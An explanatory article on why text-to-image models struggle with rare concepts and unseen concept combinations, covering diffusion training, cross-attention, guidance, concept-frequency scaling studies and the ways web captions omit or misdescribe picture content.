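# Training-data gaps and missing concept combinations in text-to-image models

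## How a model learns to draw from captioned images

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. It learns to do this from a very large collection of captioned images. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). The models usually draw common things convincingly, but they are less dependable when a prompt asks for a combination of two familiar things. A likely reason is that few or no training images show the two together.

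Almost any plausible cat satisfies the prompt "a cat", but a correct picture of "a hacker cat" has to show a single animal in the hacker's role, such as a cat sitting upright with its paws on a keyboard, code on the screen and perhaps a hood over its ears. A cat asleep on a laptop would be wrong, and so would a hooded man with a cat on his lap, even though that picture contains both a hacker and a cat. Hacking has no colour or shape of its own, so the picture must convey it through posture and props, and graders have to decide beforehand which of these to require.

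The hacker cat is a made-up example, but published failures are similar. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that prompts for "a yawning orange" and "a shrimp made of steel" produce images that drift toward an ordinary orange and shrimp. Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *DCR*, report the same drift in video generators, one of which produced a daytime rainbow when prompted for a rainbow at night.

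In this field, a concept is anything a caption can name and a picture can show, such as an object, an attribute, a count, a role, a style or a relation. A combination is two or more concepts in one image.

### From noise to picture

Most current systems follow a recipe from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). The recipe became the basis of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model. *VoT* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2026) still describes its core, a text encoder plus a diffusion decoder, as the typical design. Training starts with pairs of images and captions. Microsoft's Lens model learned from about 800 million such pairs (*Lens*, 2026). Another AI model wrote the captions from the images, using 109 words on average.

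For each pair, an autoencoder (a network that has already learned to compress images and restore them) shrinks the picture to a smaller grid of numbers. A text encoder cuts the caption into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The program then adds random noise to the compressed picture, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing of the picture remains visible. A third network, the denoising network, receives the noisy picture *z*, the noise level *t* and the caption vectors *c*, and has to predict the noise. If ε is the true noise and ε̂ the prediction, training adjusts the network so as to shrink the average of

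‖ε − ε̂(*z*, *t*, *c*)‖²

over the pairs in the collection. Lens uses a newer variant of this objective, flow matching, which likewise scores the network only on the pairs it has.

If no captioned image in the training data shows a hacker cat, training never measures how well the network handles that request. The network must then rely on what it learned from cats, hackers and everything else, which can still produce a good picture. When a model correctly draws a combination that was absent from its training data but whose parts were present, researchers call this compositional generalization.

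To make a new image, the program starts from random noise, the seed, and removes some of the predicted noise at each step. Lens takes 20 steps by default. A decoder then expands the result into a full-size picture. A different seed gives a different picture for the same prompt, so how well a model draws "hacker cat" is a success rate, and one bad image is little evidence of that rate.

Some systems generate images without denoising. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes a second family, autoregressive models, which treat an image as a sequence of discrete tokens and generate them one after another, roughly as a language model writes a sentence. These models also learn from captioned images, so they too have had no training on a combination that the captions and images lack.

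### How the words steer the picture

The prompt influences the picture through attention. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, the model computes a weight for every token of the prompt at each patch of the emerging image. The weights for a patch add up to one and determine how much information it takes from each token. In symbols, the patch receives softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)·*V*, where *Q* comes from the image patches, *K* and *V* from the tokens, and *d* is the length of the vectors. A map of the weights for one word shows which parts of the image that word affects. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) shows such maps for "bear" and "bird" at successive steps.

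Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) point out in *Attend-and-Excite* that each image patch can attend to any token, but nothing ensures that every token gets attention from at least one patch. They found two kinds of failure in Stable Diffusion. In one example, the model drew a bowl but left out the blue cat that the prompt also named, which they call catastrophic neglect. In another, it wrongly coloured a bench yellow, which is a failure of binding, the attachment of each attribute or role to the right object. To fix these failures, they adjusted the image during generation until every subject word had a strong effect on at least one patch. This could restore missing subjects from the same seeds without further training, so the model must already have been able to draw them.

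Newer models such as FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image put text and image in a single sequence and apply attention across both. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the denoising network relies on the text encoder to relate words to each other, for example to work out that "hacker" describes the cat. The study replaced each word's vector with its average over unrelated sentences that had the same word in the same position, which removed everything the encoder had worked out about the rest of the prompt. Three recent models still produced images that a judging model rated about as highly as the normal ones, including for prompts that test binding and counting. This suggests that in these models the denoising network itself works out much of how the words relate, an ability it learned from captioned images. The test left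 out a category of rare words on which the models often fail, so the finding may not hold for words the network has barely learned.

How strongly the prompt pulls is adjustable. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, worked with images labelled by class, such as a breed of dog. They dropped the label from a random share of the training examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a label and without. In a text-to-image model the prompt takes the place of the label. At each step of generation the program makes both predictions and combines them as

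(1 + *w*) · ε̂(*z*, *c*) − *w* · ε̂(*z*)

where *w* is the guidance strength. At *w* = 0 the prediction with the prompt stands as it is. Higher values exaggerate the difference that the prompt makes, and the images become less varied in exchange. Some texts count from another starting point: in *Generative Models* (2026) a strength of 0 means that the model disregards the prompt, 1 is the ordinary prediction, and anything above 1 exaggerates.

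Kang and Zwicker explain why stronger guidance may not help when a prompt for a hacker cat produces a plain cat. A higher guidance setting only lengthens a step whose direction the network has already predicted. If the prediction for "a snowy beach" points toward a beach without snow, a longer step goes the same way. When they swapped the rare part of a prompt for its common counterpart, the output closely matched what the original prompt had produced, so the rare words had made little difference.

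A language model often rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it. In Lens, a "reasoner" expands a short request into a detailed description in the style of the training captions, and the developers call such rewriting standard practice. "Hacker cat" may therefore reach the image model as several sentences about a tabby, a hood and a glowing screen, with or without the word "hacker". A user who sees a good picture cannot tell from it how the image model would have handled the bare phrase. Rewriting is also not always enough. In *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, the image model still struggled with "a sunflower with legs running" after a language model had turned the prompt into an elaborate description.

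### Counting concepts and counting combinations

A collection can contain many images of cats and many of hackers but none of hacker cats. The table gives invented counts for a collection in which each image shows one character. The last column includes characters with no occupation.

| | Chef | Doctor | Pirate | Hacker | All images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cat | 40 | 15 | 60 | 0 | 100,000 |
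| Dog | 55 | 30 | 45 | 2 | 120,000 |
| Parrot | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Octopus | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Person | 50,000 | 80,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 | 2,000,000 |

The collection contains 100,000 cats and a total of 6,002 hackers, but nearly all the hackers are people. The co-occurrence of "cat" and "hacker", the number of images or captions in which both appear, is zero. To draw a cat hacker, a model trained on this collection has to adapt what it learned about hackers from human figures to a cat's body.

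*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) uses two measures for such a grid. Coverage is the share of possible combinations that occur in training, and density is the number of images per combination that occurs. For the four animals, 10 of the 16 cells contain images, so coverage is 62.5 percent, and density averages about 56 images. Adding another thousand images of pirate parrots would raise the density without changing the coverage.

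In the same paper, every individual value appears somewhere in training, so that the tests involve only new pairings of values the model has already seen. If the hacker column were entirely empty, a failure to draw the hacker cat would show only that the model had never learned what a hacker looks like.

Researchers have used similar grids in experiments. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, crossed 45 common animals with three activities (riding a bike, playing chess, washing dishes) and tried the resulting 135 prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Towards Better Alignment* (2025) deliberately leaves some cells out of training. For example, it trains on "a cat washing dishes" and tests on "a cat playing chess". Such a cell is empty only in the extra round of training, though, and the web images the base model first learned from may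 well include a cat at a chessboard.

### Why a hacker cat might fail

We should expect a model to fail more often when a prompt combines several requirements. If it meets each of three independent requirements 70 percent of the time, it meets all three in 34.3 percent of images. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026), a survey of work on counting, spatial relations and negation, argues that real models fall below that rate because the requirements interfere with one another. In its worked example, the joint rate drops to about 20 percent. A low score on hacker cats therefore needs a special explanation only if it is lower than we would expect from the separate scores for cats and hackers.

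At least five explanations are possible, and each predicts something different.

| Possible cause | What one would observe |
|---|---|
| "Hacker" is rare in the training data | Human hackers come out badly too |
| The pair is missing | Cats and hackers come out well separately, and a search of the images themselves finds no hacker cats |
| Such pictures exist, but their captions never say "hacker" | A search of the images finds them, and a plain description of the scene works better than the phrase |
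| The model binds the parts wrongly | Cat, hood and keyboard are all there, but the hood is on a man beside the cat |
| The model can draw it but seldom does | A few images in a large batch are right, or a change in the sampling method raises the rate with no new training |

Black and colleagues give an extreme example of the third cause. Every digital image has a file size, but captions rarely mention it, so prompting a model for a small file doesn't work.

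A failure can have several causes at once. A missing pair may be why a model binds concepts badly or succeeds on only one seed in a hundred. If a plain description works where "hacker cat" fails, the word may be rare in the training data, or the captions may leave out what the images show. Only inspecting the training images can distinguish these two causes. The surest test of a missing pair is to add captioned images of hacker cats to the training data, change nothing else, and see whether the failure goes away.

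An example from Black and colleagues shows how hard it is to diagnose why a model fails at a combination. Their original model never managed "a dolphin riding a bike", one of 135 prompts in a grid of animals and activities. They then fine-tuned it on all 135 prompts with a reward for images that matched the text, but supplied no new pictures. With no successes to reward, the dolphin prompt could improve only through what the model learned from the others. Improvements also reached animals and activities outside the grid, such as a duck taking an exam. A score of zero therefore did not mean that the model lacked the separate concepts. But nobody had counted the bike-riding dolphins in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether there were any. Most of the images also became cartoon-like during fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that animals in human activities appear mostly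 as cartoons in the original data, though they allow that the model supplying the reward may have recognised cartoons more easily.

*Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) found in fine-tuning experiments that the less a new concept's training images varied, the more strongly that concept crowded out the other concept in a prompt. Counting images would not reveal this cause. If nearly every picture of a hacker shows the same hooded figure in a dark room, that figure might displace the cat when a prompt asks for a hacker cat, even if the training data includes a fair number of hacker cats.

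### Coverage gaps, blindspots and binding failures

The first two causes in the table are coverage gaps, meaning that a concept or a combination is absent from the training data or very rare in it. Researchers can establish a coverage gap without generating any images. In published work, "blindspot" describes the model instead. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, use the term for concepts that are present in the training data but absent or misrepresented in the model's images. They compare real images with images that a model generates from the same captions, and score each concept from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means equally prevalent in both sets. They call a concept suppressed if it scores below 0.1 and exaggerated if it scores above 0.9, and count both as blindspots.

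Bohacek and colleagues studied four models that had all learned from LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion captioned web images. Three of them drew a pan when the caption called for one, but the fourth, Kandinsky, left it out. A shortage of pans in LAION-5B probably doesn't explain the omission, since the other three models had learned to draw them. Still, the study found larger mismatches for rare concepts than for frequent ones, which suggests that thin data produces many blindspots, although it measured frequency in a sample of 10,000 images and not in the whole collection.

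A binding failure, by contrast, is an error in how the parts of one image fit together. It can occur even with combinations that are common in the training data, and scoring each concept separately may not detect it. Suppose a model draws cats and hackers exactly as often as the captions mention them, but always as separate figures. Neither concept would be a blindspot, even though the model never draws a cat that is a hacker.

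## Rare concepts: how frequency in the training data affects quality

The simplest coverage gap involves a single concept. If a collection holds only a few captioned images of an ocarina, a small wind instrument, a model trained on it will probably draw ocarinas badly in any setting. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* that a model's performance on a concept rises by roughly equal steps each time the number of training images showing it grows tenfold. The evidence is strong for models that recognise images but weaker for models that generate them.

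### Counting 4,029 concepts

The researchers took their concepts from 27 existing tests: 17 of image classification, two of matching images with captions and eight of image generation. In the classification tests, the concepts were the class names, such as bird species, aircraft models and activities like brushing teeth. In the other tests, they were the nouns in the captions or prompts, such as "man" and "hat" in "A man is wearing a hat". The researchers then dropped ambiguous or irrelevant terms that appeared in fewer than five test items, which left 4,029 concepts.

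They searched for these concepts in five collections, which range from about 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs. The count had three steps.

1. **Captions.** A program reduced words to their dictionary forms and built an index of the captions in which each word occurs. For a concept of several words, it looked up each word separately and kept the captions that contained them all.
2. **Images.** A tagging model called RAM++ estimated the probability that each picture shows each concept. To help it, the researchers supplied short descriptions written by GPT-4, such as that a tench is a greenish or brownish freshwater fish. They accepted a tag only at a probability of 0.7 or more, because they preferred missing some images to counting wrong ones.
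3. **Both.** The final count was the number of pairs in which the concept appeared in the caption and in the picture.

The third step matters because many captions don't describe their pictures. The relation between frequency and performance also held when the researchers used only the caption counts or only the image counts.

### Ten times the images for each equal gain

The study compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. A CLIP model scores how well a text fits a picture, so it can classify a photo by picking the best-fitting class name. The researchers grouped concepts of similar frequency, averaged the performance within each group, and plotted the averages against the logarithm of frequency. The points fell roughly on a straight line:

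performance = *a* + *b* · log₁₀(frequency)

Here *a* is the expected performance with one training image, and *b* is the gain from each tenfold increase. Suppose *a* is 20 percent and *b* is 10 points. A concept with 10 images then reaches 30 percent, one with 100 images 40 percent, one with 1,000 images 50 percent and one with 10,000 images 60 percent. Going from 30 to 40 percent takes 90 more images, and going from 50 to 60 percent takes 9,000. Doubling the number of images adds only about three points, whether from 10 to 20 or from 5,000 to 10,000.

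Those values are invented but close to some of the real ones. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, that Udandarao and colleagues report for CLIP models of one design (ViT-B-16) trained on four collections. The number in each collection's name is its approximate size in millions of pairs.

| Collection | No images found | 1–10 images | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
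| CC-3M | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| CC-12M | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

Accuracy rises along every row, but unevenly. With CC-12M, successive tenfold increases in images add 6, 14 and 11 points. The rows also differ greatly, with the LAION-400M model doing better on concepts with at most ten images than the CC-12M model does on concepts with hundreds. Predicting accuracy therefore requires knowing the rest of the collection as well as the image count. Related images likely help, so that a model trained on thousands of images of songbirds needs fewer images of another species. The 51.8 percent for concepts with no images may also be partly due to the strict tagging, which would have missed some images.

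Performance dips for very common concepts in the two smallest collections. Udandarao and colleagues suspect that many of these are words with several meanings, such as "watch", "bear" and "fly", or broad categories such as "dog", whose images vary widely.

Models might do well on common concepts simply because a large set of training images is likely to include some that closely resemble the test images. To check this, the researchers removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million image-caption pairs and examined a CLIP model trained on the rest. Its accuracy was much lower, but the log-linear relation remained. The relation also appeared in models trained on 30 million entirely synthetic pairs with a different mix of concepts. Both checks used CLIP models, so they don't show whether the relation is equally robust for image generators.

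### The long tail and "Let It Wag!"

The relation matters more because most concepts are rare. In all the collections, a few concepts have enormous counts and a great many have tiny ones, a pattern known as a long tail. More than two-thirds of the concepts that Udandarao and colleagues plotted were almost negligibly rare for the size of the collection, and the same concepts tended to be rare everywhere. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) reports that in a set of 31 million pairs, "man" occurs 1.8 million times, "cat" 180,000 times, "submarine" 332 times and "greenfinch" 24 times. "Cat" is therefore 7,500 times as common as "greenfinch", a difference worth nearly four steps of size *b*.

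Udandarao and colleagues picked 290 of the rarest concepts, among them eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, and collected 130,000 photos of them for a test named "Let It Wag!". All 40 CLIP models they tried scored 12 to 37 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object classes. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since many of the concepts are bird species or aircraft models that are hard to tell apart anyway.

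Larger models had a smaller gap. Among those trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image-text pairs, the smallest scored 25 points lower on the rare concepts than on ImageNet, and the largest scored 17 points lower. Across the larger models in the study, each extra point on ImageNet was associated with about 1.6 extra points on "Let It Wag!". The researchers leave open how a model's size affects the slope *b*.

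They also used three generators, including Stable Diffusion XL, to make pictures of the 25 rarest concepts and 25 of the most common. For each picture, a program found the most similar photo in a gallery of real ones and checked whether that photo showed the same concept. The success rate was 8 to 13 points lower for the rare concepts, depending on the generator. Stable Diffusion XL had the largest difference, but that could be because it draws common things better than the other two.

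### Does the relation hold for image generators?

The vertical axis of the main plot for the 24 generators is an aesthetic score, an automatic estimate of how attractive an image looks. This score does not measure whether the image is correct, so an attractive picture of the wrong bird can score well. Further plots use CLIP to rate how well each image fits its prompt, but CLIP models are worse at rare concepts, so a low rating may be CLIP's error. Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) warn in *CuRe* that a scoring model can also misjudge a generator's quality if the two models' training data overlap. Human ratings, which Udandarao and colleagues took from an existing benchmark, showed an inconsistent trend.

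They therefore ran a small study in which Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated headshots of 360 public figures whose names appear in its training captions with very different frequencies. Six participants compared the headshots with reference photos and rated each as accurate, somewhat accurate or wrong. Accuracy again rose roughly in line with the logarithm of frequency. This is the paper's best evidence that frequency affects whether a generator draws the right thing, but faces are an unusual case. A person's name contains no information about what they look like, whereas "tropical kingbird" at least contains the word "bird".

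In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) studied faces and art styles in more depth and found something closer to a threshold. They tested four generators, three of them versions of Stable Diffusion, on 1,600 people and artists. For each name, they counted the training images that actually showed the person or style, generated 1,000 new images, and measured the resemblance with specialised recognition models. They then used an algorithm to find the number of training images at which the average resemblance jumps. It was between about 200 and 630, depending on the generator and the kind of concept. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, it was 371 for celebrities and 212 for modern artists.

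A threshold for each concept and a straight-line trend across many concepts can both hold, because the average climbs gradually if the thresholds differ. The jump may also be less sharp than it seems, since an algorithm designed to detect a break can place one in a curve that rises steadily.

*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024), an earlier version of the study, examined the exceptions. The model drew the actor Thandiwe Newton fairly well with only 172 images under that name, but another 12,177 images were captioned with an alternative spelling, "Thandie". It drew Cacee Cobb badly despite having 706 images of her. She was alone in only six of them, and the researchers suspect that crowded pictures make it harder to link a name to a face. A word such as "hacker" could be hard to learn for the same reason if most of its pictures are full of other things.

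### Changing the frequency on purpose

So far most of this evidence is correlational. Images of common concepts may also be more varied, higher in resolution or more accurately captioned, and any of these could improve the results. Changing a concept's frequency and retraining the model would test whether frequency itself matters.

Verma and colleagues checked their thresholds by training models on new concepts with different numbers of images, and the results came within 10 percent of the original estimates. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a similar experiment with an everyday attribute. When the share of training images showing someone in a hat fell below about 1 percent, the model's success with "a man wearing a hat" dropped sharply. In both experiments, generators needed some minimum number of relevant images, but that minimum can't be a fixed share of the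 data. One percent of the 2.3 billion pairs used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 would be 23 million images, while Verma and colleagues estimated the model's threshold for celebrities at a few hundred.

The largest intervention again concerns CLIP. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, sorted a collection of 130 million pairs into clusters of similar images and changed how often each cluster came up in training. A cluster with *c* images received a share of the training examples proportional to

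*c*^α

With α = 1, every image is equally likely to be selected, while with α = 0, every cluster contributes equally. Liang and colleagues chose 0.2, at which a cluster of a million images supplies only about four times as many examples as a cluster of a thousand, instead of the usual thousand times as many.

Accuracy on "Let It Wag!" rose from 36.2 to 46.5 percent with the same number of training examples, and accuracy on ImageNet rose by three points. This is good evidence that frequency itself matters, at least for recognition. It also complicates the log-linear relation, which counts distinct images, because Liang and colleagues showed the model existing pictures of rare things more often and pictures of common things less often, without adding new pictures of rare things. In a smaller trial, however, complete equality (α = 0) did slightly worse than α = 0.2 on both tests.

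### Newer generators and larger collections

In 2025, Rege and colleagues tested image generators including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1 [dev], Ideogram 2.0 and DALL-E 3, and found that rare concepts still caused problems. Their test covers 300 cultural artefacts from 64 countries, including banku, which they describe as a type of dumpling from Ghana. In their example, the name alone produced a picture of a bank, and adding the country produced a man. Food appeared only when the prompt also said that banku is a dumpling, and a Ghanaian participant found that it looked like a generic dumpling.

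Rege and colleagues also compared pictures made from an artefact's name with pictures made from its category. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity was 0.83 for pierogi, the Polish dumpling, and 0.49 for banku. They take a low value to suggest that the artefact is rare in the training data, but they did not count images. They therefore confirm that newer models have the expected weak spots, but they do not test the log-linear relation. Outsiders can rarely test it on recent generators because developers often keep the training data private, even when they release the model.

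Bohacek and colleagues found larger mismatches for rare concepts, which also suggests that frequency matters. The mismatches were largest among concepts that the models did not generate often enough.

A bigger collection doesn't help all concepts equally. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compares recognition models trained on 10 billion and 100 billion pairs, with the same total number of training examples. If the log-linear relation held for every concept, ten times as much data with the same mix should add *b* points to each. But the largest model's error on ImageNet fell only from 25.6 to 24.9 percent. The gains were larger on tests of cultural diversity, which suggests that improvement levels off for common concepts while rarer ones still benefit from more data.

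Developers can also create a gap by cleaning their data. Many discard images that look poor or carry watermarks, and some of these may be among the few pictures of a rare concept. *LACON* (2026) keeps such images and gives the generator a quality score for each, so users can still ask for a clean result. The resulting model drew rare concepts better than a baseline in side-by-side examples. The researchers attribute the improvement to keeping rare images that filtering would discard, though the examples alone can't rule out other effects of the method.

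### When both concepts are common

None of this explains why a model would fail at a hacker cat if it draws cats and hackers well. The invented collection in the previous section had 100,000 cats and 6,002 hackers, far more than any threshold Verma and colleagues found. The log-linear relation predicts good results for each concept but makes no prediction for the pair, because its count is zero and zero has no logarithm. Udandarao and colleagues say that they analysed concepts only in isolation. Their counting method would also be unreliable for this pair, because a search for captions with both "hacker" and "cat" would also find captions about a hacker who owns a cat.

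*RADIANCE* (2026) uses the term "compositional rarity" for cases in which a model knows the parts but has seldom or never seen them paired.

The frequency of the individual concepts still has some influence. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports that the frequency of individual objects in CLIP's training data predicts how well it handles images that combine them, even when the objects never appeared together. So replacing "hacker" with a rarer synonym would probably make the hacker cat even harder to generate.

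But more images of each concept may not be enough. *Imbalance in Balance* fine-tuned a generator on pianos and submarines, which never appeared in the same training image, and then prompted it for both together. With 3,000 images of pianos and 30 of submarines, the generator succeeded on 16 percent of the prompts. With 15,000 and 150, it succeeded on 20 percent. Cutting the piano images to 150, to match the submarines, raised the rate to 56 percent. A second pair, volcanoes and twins, gave 28, 20 and 64 percent. Each figure is based on only 25 captions, so the small differences mean little, but the increase after balancing is large for both pairs.

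Training on a hundred times as many images of pianos as of submarines seems to have made the generator worse at combining the two, although under the log-linear relation the extra images should have improved the pianos themselves. The effect of such an imbalance may depend on the size of the training set, which *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) varies separately from the balance of concepts. Even with equal numbers of each, the generator failed on 11 of the 25 captions for a piano and a submarine.

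## Captions that do not say what the picture shows

A concept can appear in thousands of training images and still be something the model can't produce from a prompt, because training connects a picture only with the words of its caption. Suppose a collection includes 5,000 photographs of cats at laptops that their owners captioned "working from home". A few hundred show a cat with its paws on the keys and code on the screen, which a grader would accept as a hacker cat. But none of the captions contains the word "hacker" or even "cat".

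If photographs of cats at keyboards are captioned "working from home", the network learns to draw cats at keyboards for that phrase, and someone who uses it in a prompt may get a cat they didn't want. The network learns "hacker" from other pictures, mostly of people in hoods, so a prompt for "hacker cat" doesn't use what it learned from the cat photographs. A plain description of the scene can help only if the network has learned the words in it from other captions.

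Whether this collection has a coverage gap depends on whether one searches its images or its captions. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* treats captions that describe a concept too vaguely as a separate obstacle from the concept being rare.

### What people write beside pictures

Web collections such as LAION take their captions from alt-text, which websites attach to images mainly for people who can't see them. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generators, describes raw web captions as short, noisy and more about a picture's context than its content. Many are written to attract search engines. *Language-only Efficient Training of Zero-shot Composed Image Retrieval* (2023) quotes a caption from another web collection, COYO-700M, that reads "Load image into Gallery viewer, Trevor Medium Highland Cow", which is a shop's button label followed by a product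 name.

Udandarao and colleagues measured how often a caption and its picture have nothing in common. For each pair, they listed which of their 4,029 concepts the caption names and which the tagging model finds in the image, and counted the pair as mismatched if the two lists shared no concept. They also judged 200 random pairs from most of the collections themselves, calling a pair mismatched if the caption was irrelevant to the image.

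| Collection | Mismatched pairs | Share of all pairs | Share in the human check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CC-3M | 557,683 | 16.81% | 18.0% |
| CC-12M | 2,143,784 | 17.25% | 14.5% |
| YFCC-15M | 5,409,248 | 36.48% | 40.5% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 23,104,076 | 14.34% | not checked |
| LAION-400M | 21,996,097 | 5.31% | 7.0% |

YFCC-15M does worst, probably because nobody filtered its text for quality. Its pictures come from Flickr, a photo-sharing site where people tend to write about the occasion rather than what is in the picture, with captions such as "Working from home".

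The low figure for LAION-400M doesn't rule out incomplete captions, because one shared concept is enough for a match. A photograph captioned "my cat working from home" counts as a match because of the word "cat", although the caption omits the laptop, the code and anything to do with hacking. The measure can also wrongly flag a relevant caption, since the tagging model makes mistakes and a caption may name something in words that an exact search doesn't recognise.

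Captions also differ from prompts in vocabulary. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023) compared the words in a million LAION-400M captions with those in three sets of prompts that users had typed into image generators. The captions contained 26 percent of the terms in the Midjourney set and 43 percent of those in DiffusionDB. They contained 81 percent of the terms in the third set, which the study calls relatively clean, so misspellings and other noise probably account for part of the difference. A larger sample of captions would also have contained more of the prompt terms.

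Even common words can cause problems if captions and prompts use them differently. For example, training captions often state a person's gender where a prompt names only an occupation. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) compared gender bias in a model's images with the bias in its training data. The model appeared to amplify the bias, but most of that effect disappeared once the study accounted for the difference in wording.

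### Leaving out the obvious

Even a careful caption leaves out most of the picture. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, attribute this to reporting bias, people's tendency not to mention what seems obvious or irrelevant. Someone who posts a picture of a crowd writes "at the game today!" and does not say how many people are in it. For the same reason, the phrase "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana". The explanation draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers try to say as much as the listener needs and no more.

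Kamath and colleagues searched LAION-2B for words that express spatial relations, counts, negation and order in time. They then read 100 matching captions from each group to see how often the word described something visible in the picture.

| What the words express | Captions that contain such a word | Estimated share where it describes the picture |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spatial relation ("left of") | 0.3% | 0.1% |
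| Count | 8.8% | 1.7% |
| Negation | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Time ("before", "after") | 0.9% | 0.2% |

By comparison, the single word "black" occurs in 3.2 percent of the captions.

A smaller sample gave similar results. *ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a test of prompts that combine several concepts, used the AI model GPT-4o to sort the content of 1,000 LAION captions into eight categories. Of the 882 captions that named an object, 476 gave a colour and 269 a style, but only 24 gave a shape and 20 a spatial relation. Almost everything in a photograph has a shape and a position, so the captions were leaving this information out. The average caption covered 2.75 of the eight categories, and none covered more than six.

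Some omissions do more harm than others. Kamath and colleagues argue that a model can cope with the missing "yellow" because a colour looks much the same on any object, so the model can learn yellow from cars and apply it to bananas. But "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". "Hacker" seems closer to "before" than to "yellow", since the posture and clothing that mark a human hacker have to change to fit a cat.

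A larger collection of web captions will have the same omissions, because the people who write them have the same habits. Kamath and colleagues tested this with 32 CLIP models trained on between 80 million and two billion image-caption pairs. Larger models and collections did not improve the recognition of spatial relations or order in time, and they helped very little with negation. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching people would require vastly more computing. The tested models recognise images rather than generate them, so the results show that captions are a poor source for learning such words, but not how badly a generator will draw them.

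Reporting bias also affects counts of concepts made by searching captions. Verma and colleagues looked for the faces of ten celebrities in 100,000 random LAION images, and found few pictures of them with captions that left out the name. People usually mention a celebrity, but the researchers warn that the same method would fail for phones, shoes and trees, which are so common that people leave them out of captions. A caption search for a hacker cat could miss nearly every relevant picture.

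People leave these details out of captions more from habit than because they are hard to describe. Kamath and colleagues asked people to describe 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, a widely used set of captioned photographs, two captions in 100 contained a correct negation and two mentioned something about before or after. When the researchers explicitly asked for these details, the numbers rose to 52 and 44.

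### How seldom captions say "not"

In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found negation in 2.91 million of the 414 million captions in LAION-400M, or 0.704 percent. Words such as "no", "not" and "without" made up 0.08 percent of all words. Later work often repeats that about 0.7 percent of training captions contain a negation. Kulkarni, for instance, gives the figure as "less than 0.7%" in a student poster, *Generative Image Models do NOT "Know" how to interpret "No"*.

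A model probably learns nothing about pictures from most of these negations. Park and colleagues' examples include a recipe for ribs with which "you will NOT fail" and advice on changing a car battery "WITHOUT losing settings". Similarly, Kamath and colleagues estimate that 0.8 percent of captions in LAION-2B contain a negation, but only about 0.1 percent contain one that describes the image.

Kulkarni tested six image generators on prompts with negations and reports failure rates between 67 and 84 percent. An image counted as a failure if an automatic scorer rated it a better match for the prompt with the negation removed than for the original prompt. The scorer is also a model trained on images and text, so some of the reported failures may be scoring errors.

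Park and colleagues showed that better captions can partly fix the problem. Given an existing caption, a language model suggested an object likely to be in the scene. A second model checked that the object was absent from the picture, and the language model then added its absence to the caption. This method and a similar one, based on questions whose answer was "no", produced 229,000 image-caption pairs, all with pictures from existing collections. The researchers used the pairs to fine-tune the text encoders of several CLIP models. In choosing between captions that differed on whether an object was present or absent, one model's accuracy rose from 67 to 80 percent. Image generators that used the fine-tuned text encoder also handled negation better.

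### The training appearance ratio

*The Association Between Training Data and Text-to-Image Generation Capabilities* turns the mismatch between captions and pictures into a number for each set of entities:

training appearance ratio = images that depict the entities ÷ captions that mention them

If 1,000 captions mention both a cat and a laptop but only 400 of their images show both, the ratio is 0.4. The study covers prompts that name only a few entities, often two or three, which models can still get wrong. It finds a positive and statistically significant correlation between the ratio and the rate of successful images, stronger than for earlier measures based on frequency alone.

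A likely reason is that when a caption names a cat and a laptop but the picture shows only a cat, training rewards the network for leaving out the laptop. If this happens often, the network learns that a prompt for two things needn't produce both. However, the study is correlational, and pairs with a low ratio may be hard to draw for other reasons.

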